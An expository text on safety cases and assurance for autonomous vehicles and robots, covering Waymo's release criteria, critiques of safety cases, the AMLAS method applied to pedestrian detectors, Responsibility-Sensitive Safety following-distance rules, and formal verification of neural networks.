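The depot could monitor the assumption about speed with an indicator that counts everyone who passes the gate faster than 3 metres per second. A second indicator could count the people the robot failed to detect, and a third could count the times a stranded robot stayed on the pavement for more than two minutes. A separate camera at the gate should do the first two counts, because the robot's sensors would not register the people they missed.

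Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as the rate at which the perception software fails. Lagging indicators measure harm or something close to it, but serious crashes are rare, so a small fleet may run for a long time without producing useful data. Leading indicators give results much sooner, but developers have to compare predictions based on them with what later happens to check whether they predict harm.

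When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to find out why, and then correct the machine or the argument. Wagner and Carlan list grounding the fleet in the meantime as one possible response. Uber's operators in Tempe routinely met jaywalkers, so an indicator that counted jaywalkers would have refuted any claim that the software could safely ignore them, well before anyone died.

### Waymo's case and release criteria

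Waymo has published more than most companies about how it builds its safety case, but it has not published the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe *Building a Credible Case for Safety* as "a methods paper, not a results paper". The company's top-level goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's standards.

Waymo writes its arguments as tables in ordinary language. For each method of evaluating its cars, Waymo must support the sub-claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. One method tests how well the cars avoid collisions when another road user causes the conflict. To pass, the cars must do at least as well as a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road. Waymo must justify its choice of model as well as report the results. The method doesn't cover conflicts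 that Waymo's own cars start, so the case needs other methods for those.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company uses them for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Several concern driving, including obedience to traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the predicted number of collisions per million miles compared with human drivers. One covers improper stops and stranded cars, which pose the same hazard as the robot that blocks the pavement. Others concern the company's own work, such as cybersecurity and whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope.

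The staff responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. Besides accepting or rejecting a release, the board can cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities and introduce the software in stages, all of which limit the harm if the predictions are wrong. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

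Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets for the twelve criteria. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and say the criteria alone are not sufficient. Outsiders therefore know which criteria Waymo assesses before a release, but not the thresholds or the results.

According to Waymo (2025), auditors from the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff, and confirmed that Waymo's handling of its safety case meets the international standard ISO 15026-2 and an industry guideline. The audit covered Waymo's process for managing and assessing the case, so it is good evidence that the company follows its own procedures but much weaker evidence that the case's conclusion about its cars is true.

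### Looking only for support

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has criticised safety cases since at least 2011 because they encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the machine is unsafe.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems' safety case for the fleet, drawn up in the preceding years, should have caught the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because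 it had flown for decades. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open", and its customer, the Ministry of Defence, did not realise this. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo respond directly to Leveson's criticism. Their tables have one column for the limits of each argument and another for counter-arguments, where the case's writers must name an alternative and say why they rejected it. Favarò and colleagues concede that her criticism may still apply to their format. Waymo also separates the people who write the case from those who run the evaluation methods, and a further reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

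Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a more thorough remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the writers of a safety case to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from the claims below it. The writers record and investigate each defeater, then refute it with evidence, change the machine or the argument, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They finish when they know of no unresolved doubt that would change the decision to release the machine, and can't reasonably imagine one.

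Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step in the argument to be deductive where possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. In most safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one more likely. For the pavement robot, "it detects people at 6 metres" and "it stops in 1.5 seconds" do not together imply that it stops in time. The argument also needs a claim about how fast people move, such as "nobody exceeds 3 metres per second". A reviewer who sees that claim in writing will probably notice that people on scooters can go faster.

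As a method, this answers Leveson's objection fairly well because it requires people to look for problems. It can't account for defeaters that nobody thinks of, and there may be many of these in an open environment. People writing a safety case under pressure to finish could also list weak objections and rebut them.

Independent review is the usual protection against that, but the Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved BAE's work without having read its reports, according to Haddon-Cave. Reviewers are useful only if they have the time, access and authority to reject a case.

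### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. The difficulty shows up even in the robot's five sub-claims. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent.

But the errors may have a common cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument that the engineers used in every test. If the claims are either all true or all false, the figure is 95 per cent, and if no two can be false at once, it is 75 per cent. Engineers seldom know which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. Splitting the argument into ten claims at 95 per cent would lower the independent figure to 60 per cent, so a case could score worse for being argued more carefully. None of these figures accounts for the scooter if nobody has thought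 of it.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. Advocates had mostly supported each method with a worked example that gave a reasonable-looking answer. Favarò and colleagues say that combining every source of risk in a complex system into one number is not currently achievable, so Waymo's final judgement is qualitative. This avoids false precision, but it makes the decision depend on the judgement of the people who make it.

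There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Supporters rely mainly on practitioners' reports that writing the argument exposes gaps. Industries usually adopt safety cases along with other reforms, as British offshore operators did after Piper Alpha, so a later fall in accidents could be due to any of these changes. A more modest, practical reason to write a safety case is that a company has to decide whether to release its machine anyway, and other people can check its reasons only if it writes them down.

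### Cases for AI, and cases written by AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers write safety cases for AI and why the traditional form fits badly. Engineers of an aircraft control system decide what it will do before they build it, whereas developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities after training. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. That argument is weak if nobody established that the old arrangement was safe. A supplier may also update a model without telling the company that uses it, which leaves the safety case describing an earlier version.

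The last problem is less serious for a company like Waymo, which controls its own software and reviews each release. It would matter a lot for a care robot that relied on another company's language model to interpret what a patient wanted.

Lee and colleagues found that teams also use the same words for different things, so one team's "robustness claim" may not match another's. They propose common categories and reusable templates, and try them on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The trial is some evidence that the templates are workable, but it didn't test them on a machine that could physically injure people.

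Language models can also help to write safety cases. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo formal versions of argument patterns and had them fill in the details for particular systems. The models followed the patterns but mishandled some of the relationships between the parts and did worse than human experts, so the researchers recommended using them with human help. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

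The main risk is that a fluent model can make a weak case look as thorough as a strong one, and a reviewer may have only the text to go on. A better model would not remove this risk. Favarò and colleagues observe that the quality of an argument does not establish the quality of the driving system. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and colleagues, 2024) proposes using models to suggest defeaters, which carries less risk. If a model suggests an unfounded objection to the pavement robot's case, an engineer loses a few minutes, but if it invents a brake test, the robot may go into service with its brakes untested.

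## What evidence can be given for a component learned from data?

The safety case for a driverless car has to include a claim that the car detects pedestrians, and a neural network usually does the detecting. Engineers have decades of practice in producing evidence for ordinary software, but most such evidence reveals little about a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Why code review and coverage fall short

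In traditional safety-critical software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. If an aircraft must warn its crew when it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, a reviewer can find the line that checks both conditions. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests exercise, because untested code may do something that no requirement calls for. Aviation's strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The landing-gear warning needs three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

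*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector with about 7.5 million weights in 191 layers. The code that multiplies and adds the weights is short, and nearly all of it runs for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can give almost full code coverage. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) notes that this measure does not apply to neural networks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a reviewer could read all 7.5 million without learning whether the network would find a child in the rain. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, describe the same break in traceability in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

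Engineers can still review and test the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that passes its output to the brakes. For the network itself, they need evidence about its requirements, its training data and its measured behaviour.

### Turning "do not hit pedestrians" into numbers

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for gathering this evidence. Like York's later guidance for whole machines, it gives engineers a template for part of the argument at each stage. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release.

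Two projects show how the method works for a pedestrian detector. Gauerhof and colleagues, from Bosch and York, considered a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing in daylight in Britain. Borg and colleagues took an emergency braking system called SMIRK through all six stages. SMIRK assists a human driver and exists only in a simulator, where it operates on a country road in clear weather with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

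In the first stage, scoping, engineers work out what the whole machine needs from the learned component. For example, a car must stop if someone is crossing, so its detector must find that person early enough for the car to brake. If a separate sensor with no learned parts could also trigger the brakes, the requirements on the detector would be less strict.

In the second stage, engineers turn this need into requirements that they can measure. Gauerhof and colleagues set three for the detector's performance.

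| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |
| Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |

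Gauerhof and colleagues put the stopping distance at around 50 metres, assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h and that comfortable braking takes off about 20 km/h each second. But a car braking steadily at that rate stops in 3 seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h, and covers only 25 metres. The 50-metre requirement therefore leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for detecting the person and deciding to brake. If the car braked half as hard, it would need the whole 50 metres just to stop. Under AMLAS, engineers have to validate such requirements by expert review or simulation, and a reviewer could check this one by hand.

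Engineers also write robustness requirements, under which the detector must keep performing as conditions vary. For example, it might have to find people in any daylight and any pose. SMIRK's version covers only upright pedestrians, so a detector could meet it and still miss someone who had fallen in the road.

### What the data must contain

A network gets much of its specification from its examples, so the third stage of AMLAS deals with data. Engineers write requirements for four properties of the data and then check whether the data meets those requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues did this for JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

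| Property | What it means | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The images match the intended place and camera | Suitable cameras, but no British crossings |
| Complete | The images cover the conditions the car will meet | No fog, nobody running, and most people much closer than 50 metres |
| Balanced | No important group or condition is too scarce | Five locations, with the vast majority of videos from one of them |
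| Accurate | The labels are correct | Little information about how people had drawn and checked them |

The data set also lacked people with disabilities and people with umbrellas, though the second gap was less serious. Gauerhof and colleagues had expected a public data set to fall short. They used the requirements to identify what was missing and therefore what they would have to film.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve because conditions multiply. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight degrees of obstruction:

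43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.

Some situations will have no images in the data, and engineers must identify these gaps and explain why they are acceptable. They can fill some gaps with simulated images, such as images of a child running in front of a fast car, which nobody can safely film. They then need evidence that the simulated child is enough like a real one.

Label accuracy matters because engineers use the labels to judge the network as well as to train it. If a label leaves out a pedestrian's outstretched arm, the detector can appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it doesn't. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore require each labelled box to contain the whole person and to be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. In a study of retinal scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when specialists settled their disagreements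 over its labels instead of taking a majority vote.

Engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the network on the first and test it on the second. A separate team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden from the developers and uses it to look for failures. If developers could see those images, they might adjust the network until it handled them but not similar ones. SMIRK's verification data included three human figures that the developers had not used: a child, a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker.

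### Training, verifying and deploying SMIRK

In the fourth stage, developers train the network and record the reasons for their choices. One choice for SMIRK was the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. A low threshold means the network misses fewer people but causes more unnecessary braking, which can also kill. The developers chose a threshold that kept false alarms rare. They also added an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car would not brake for a traffic cone.

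The fifth stage is verification. Engineers from a different company tested SMIRK on 208,884 images, with these results for the detector and anomaly detector together.

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 metres with a missed pedestrian | 7% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 3% | 2.3% |
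| Largest position error within 80 metres | 50 cm | 12.8 cm |

Borg and colleagues give two different values for the third limit. They require 99 per cent of five-frame sequences to have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but their results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's 2.3 per cent meets only the looser limit.

The last stage is deployment, when engineers put the component into the machine and test the two together. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Engineers must also keep checking that their assumptions hold once the machine is in service. If they trained a detector only for daylight, for example, the car needs to measure the light and respond when it fades.

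These results show that engineers can complete the method and publish all the evidence. They provide little evidence about performance on real roads, since the developers trained the detector on three simulated human figures, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### What an average can hide

If 1 per cent of a detector's test images show people at dusk, the detector could miss the people in all of them and still score 99 per cent.

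SMIRK's developers found a milder case of this in their own tests. The detector found 99.9 per cent of pedestrians overall, but only 78 per cent of those who were partly outside the picture as they entered or left it. These pedestrians appeared in only 778 of the 139,526 test images but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. A detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 29 per cent. For unobstructed figures, the rate was 47 per cent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8 per cent for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. A car at 60 km/h most needs to detect people when they are far away, and so look small.

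Subgroup scores also have to be read against the requirements. In the verification data, SMIRK's detector found about 94 per cent of children and 99.9 per cent of adults, but more than nine in ten of the children it missed were over 80 metres away, beyond the range in the requirements. Within 80 metres, the complete component found 99.4 per cent of children.

With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 2,600 of about 67,600 images, up from 54 without it. The woman's misses rose only from 74 to 87. The anomaly detector probably rejected him because nobody in the training data dressed like him, much as Koopman's team found with people in yellow clothing. Testers can check only the subgroups they think of and have labelled, and this increase shows up in the published scores for men only because he was the sole adult man in the verification data. If the testers had included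 nine other men in ordinary clothes, the average for men could have hidden most of it.

Averages also count all mistakes equally, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A car's camera takes many pictures of each pedestrian, so the car can compensate for some misses. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that takes a majority vote over several frames because its detector falls short of 80 per cent accuracy on some of them. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are independent. Two detectors might each miss pedestrians in 20 per cent of frames. If the first misses at random, voting will correct most of its errors. But voting won't help if the second detects four people in five perfectly and never detects the fifth, perhaps because of an odd pose or a costume.

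| Frames in the vote | Pedestrians missed, first detector | Pedestrians missed, second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 20% |

The two detectors have the same score per frame, but voting across frames doesn't help the second because whatever makes it fail in one frame is still there in the next.

SMIRK's results show that real misses cluster, even in a simple simulation. In the developers' tests, the detector missed a pedestrian in 0.17 per cent of frames within 80 metres. There are ten ways to choose two frames from five, so if the misses had been independent, the number of five-frame sequences with two or more misses would have been about

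10 × 0.0017² × 101,564 ≈ 3.

The developers counted 216.

The anomaly detector made the clustering of misses worse. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object from then on, so one doubtful frame can become a long run of misses. In the verification data, the number of sequences with two or more misses rose from 201 to 3,499 when the testers switched the detector on.

A score per frame is a poor basis for a claim about collisions. A better measure would be the number of pedestrians the detector misses until it is too late for the car to stop. The Uber car in Tempe tracked a woman for 5.6 seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian. A second kind of sensor can make up for a detector's misses only if it can trigger the brakes by itself. SMIRK has radar as well as a camera, but it brakes only when both indicate a pedestrian in its path, so the radar reduces false alarms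 but cannot make up for the camera's misses.

### Standards for learned components

AMLAS is guidance that companies may choose to follow. Standards bodies have been writing their own documents, and most are recent or unfinished.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements the standards on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard.

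ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for machinery and industry in general, describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, will cover the same three uses, according to BSI, the British standards body. The comment period on the draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

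Aviation's standard is late. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and the first SAE ballot on a draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a supporting report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as due in June 2027.

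The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Engineers can use it up to assurance level C, the level for "major" failures, which are not expected to kill anyone. It therefore cannot be used to gain approval for a network whose own failure could bring down an aircraft. Designers can sometimes lower the level a component needs by adding independent protection around it.

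The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such a standard would support. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on general proposals for trustworthy AI. By September 2026 it was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### When one network does everything

AMLAS assumes that engineers can identify a component with a defined job, such as finding pedestrians. Some newer systems have no such component. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and plain-language instructions directly into the movements of a car or robot. Developers train the whole network to produce suitable actions, so it need not make a list of pedestrians at any point.

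This removes the output that the earlier requirements applied to. Engineers can't check whether the network located a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres if it never reports a location. If the car fails to brake, they may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and responded wrongly. They could train the network to mark pedestrians as an extra output, but accurate marks would not prove that its driving depended on them.

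In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to divide the argument and apply it to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. They begin with what the whole system must do, such as reach its destination and reject dangerous instructions. They then divide the claims about instructions among nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing.

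This part of the argument uses two patterns, one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it carries out safe ones. "Reverse" may be harmless in an empty car park and fatal with someone behind the car, so engineers have to judge each instruction together with its setting. They extend the usual hazard analysis, which lists only what can go wrong, to include the expected results of safe instructions. A kitchen robot that takes spoken orders would need similar claims about when to obey.

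Evidence for such claims has to come mainly from watching the whole system drive. This tests the behaviour that matters to the pedestrian, but engineers learn less from each test about why the car behaved as it did. If they know that a detector fails on small figures, they can predict trouble at long range in many situations. They can predict much less from knowing only that a car failed at one simulated intersection. The safety case for SimLingo still includes a claim that it processes camera information properly, but SimLingo has no separate detector whose errors engineers could measure to support that claim.

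In return, the system avoids some faults that arise between modules. For example, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it changed her classification, and a single network has no such hand-written step. Vision-language-action systems can also describe in words what they are doing and why. Yu and colleagues expect this to help passengers understand the car and feel safer.

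Those explanations could also help engineers, but they are another output of the same network. An explanation might cite a pedestrian when the car is actually slowing because of the brake lights ahead. Engineers could test this in a simulator by removing the pedestrian and leaving the brake lights on. If the car slows exactly as before, the explanation was wrong.

Yu and colleagues present their work as a first step and have yet to extend the patterns to ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between what the car is told and what its camera shows, or the network's own uncertainty. Their example shows how engineers could organise an argument about SimLingo but does not establish how reliably SimLingo refuses a dangerous order.

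## Can safe behaviour be proved mathematically?

A mathematical proof covers every case that fits a stated model, including cases that engineers would not think to try when testing a driving system such as SimLingo. The Therac-25's programmers, for example, could have tried to prove that the beam never comes on at X-ray strength unless the X-ray target is in its path. The proof would have had to hold for every order and speed of typing, so the attempt would probably have exposed the flag that the program cleared too early.

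A proof also depends on its assumptions. If the program reads the turntable's position from a switch and the switch sticks, the proof remains correct but the patient may receive an overdose.

### A rule for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out driving rules precise enough to reason about mathematically, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and doubted that test miles alone could show that a car was safe enough.

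RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules as formulas. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see far, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a minimum gap to the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind takes time to respond, speeds up in the meantime and then brakes only moderately. The gap that prevents a collision is

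d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2c).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the cars | To be found |
| v | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| t | Response time of the car behind | 1 s |
| a | Most that the car behind accelerates while responding | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least that the car behind then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| c | Most that the car ahead brakes | 8 m/s² |

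The first two terms give the distance that the car behind covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the distance that the car ahead covers while stopping. If the total is negative, the minimum gap is zero. In the example,

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, that is nearly three seconds of driving.

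RSS also has a rule for when the gap becomes too short, for example because the car ahead has slowed down. The car behind may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than c and doesn't reverse. The car starts parked, without having hit the car ahead. Once it is moving, it cannot collide before the gap becomes too short. At that moment there is still just enough room for the required response, which leaves the car either stationary or with a safe gap. The same reasoning applies every time the gap becomes too short, so the proof covers any sequence of speeding up and slowing down without listing the sequences.

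Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car in heavy traffic can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obey the strictest. This works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required cars to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### What the answer depends on

The required gap changes a great deal with the assumptions.

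| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Car behind always brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Car behind can be sure of only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 76.7 m |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

To be certain, a designer would assume that the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because driving that defensively would prevent a normal flow of traffic. But assuming any lower maximum braking rate leaves some risk. Suppose a car keeps the 56.5-metre gap and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. In the worst case, the car behind needs five metres more than it has and hits the other at about 23 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking was false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues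 want regulators to set these values, because these determine what each driver may expect of the others.

RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It defines who is to blame for a collision but does not guarantee that there will be none. A driver surrounded by cars on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will swerve into theirs, and can avoid such situations only by not driving. Unless every road user obeys the rules and stays within the assumed limits, collisions will still happen, and they can kill passengers in a car that is not at fault.

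The calculation also relies on distances and speeds from the car's sensors, so the car cannot calculate its gap to a vehicle ahead that it has not detected.

### Checking a network on every input at once

Neural networks supply many of those measurements, and researchers have also developed methods for trying to prove that every input in a chosen region gives an output with a chosen property. For example, the region could be every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most one brightness level in each colour of each pixel, and the property could be that the network still reports a pedestrian. Even if the photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels, it has 3,072 brightness values, so the number of images in the region has 1,466 digits.

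Nobody could test every possible input, so a verification program calculates bounds on what each neuron can output. A tiny network, for example, might have one input, x, between 0 and 2. The first neuron outputs x. The second outputs x − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The network subtracts the second output from the first, and engineers want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on the output |
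|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The upper bound for the whole range is 2, which neither proves nor disproves the property. It is too high because it combines the first neuron's largest output with the second's smallest, and no single x produces both. Splitting the range into three brings every upper bound down to 1.5 or less, which proves the property. Real verification programs use tighter bounds than these, but they may still need an enormous number of splits. They also search for counterexamples, since one input that breaks the property disproves it.

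### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its output is a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

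Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these prototype networks in *Reluplex* (2017). The networks were about ten times larger than the largest that earlier methods could handle. One property was that the network orders a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this exactly because "straight ahead" is a range of angles.

The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition for verification programs, three entrants settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

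But these properties concern single pieces of advice, and an aircraft receives new advice every second. A turn that is sensible at one moment can be part of a sequence that ends in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the closed loop, in which the aircraft follows the network's advice and its new position becomes the next input.

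They started from every state in which the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the networks' advice would have led there. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid. They also assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found cases in which the original networks, without any rounding, guided the aircraft into a collision from more than 18 kilometres apart. They could prove the rounded version safe only with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. They analysed an early prototype, so their result is not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

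### How far network verification had come by 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters per network | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, which labels photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
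| Indoor objects seen by a slightly moved camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic signs | About 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

VGG-16 is about 18 times the size of SMIRK's pedestrian detector, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. The vision transformers are far smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound.

The input regions limit the practical value of these results more than the sizes of the networks do. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a running engine moves a car's camera further than that. α,β-CROWN produced no proofs for the traffic signs. In each of the 36 problems, it found a counterexample, which was a permitted change to the pixels that made the network misread the sign.

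Regions that limit the change to each pixel also exclude most of what happens on a street. When a pedestrian turns sideways, many pixels change a lot, but in a coordinated way. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) criticises pixel limits for missing this structure and models geometric changes to the image instead.

The verification programs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues accept a claimed proof unless another entrant finds a valid counterexample. In the main part of the competition, they penalised eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, at least once for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but received ten such penalties on other problems, and the transformer set contains few cases that would expose a false proof. The organisers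 hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs that include a camera

The obvious property to prove for a driverless car is that its network detects the pedestrian in every image containing one. The proof would have to define this set of images, called the input region, by mathematical conditions on the pixels, and no known conditions separate images with pedestrians from those without. Engineers use a trained network because they can't write such conditions. Using the network's own output as the definition would make the proof circular, since the network would then be right about every image.

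One way round this is to assume a limit on the errors of perception and prove that the car is safe within it. Suppose the car in the following-distance example may overestimate the gap by up to 3 metres and the other car's speed by up to 2 m/s. A car that it measures at 20 m/s may really be travelling at 18 m/s and so stop sooner. The required gap becomes

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 18²/16 = 61.25 metres,

and the car should keep a measured gap of 64.25 metres to allow for the error in distance. The proof no longer mentions images at all.

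Engineers then have to show by testing that the errors stay within those limits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes "perception contracts", which work out how accurate perception must be for the whole system to be safe. It also warns that a new environment can break the assumptions, and proposes measuring whether they still hold. Limiting the size of the error doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no measurement to correct. The contract has to limit how often and for how long the network can miss someone, and SMIRK's misses tended to come in runs.

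Other researchers replace the camera with an image generator that the verification program can analyse. The generator takes a state, such as the car's speed and distance from an obstacle, and produces the picture the camera would record. The driving network responds to that picture, a model of the car's motion gives the next state, and the cycle repeats. The program calculates bounds through the whole loop.

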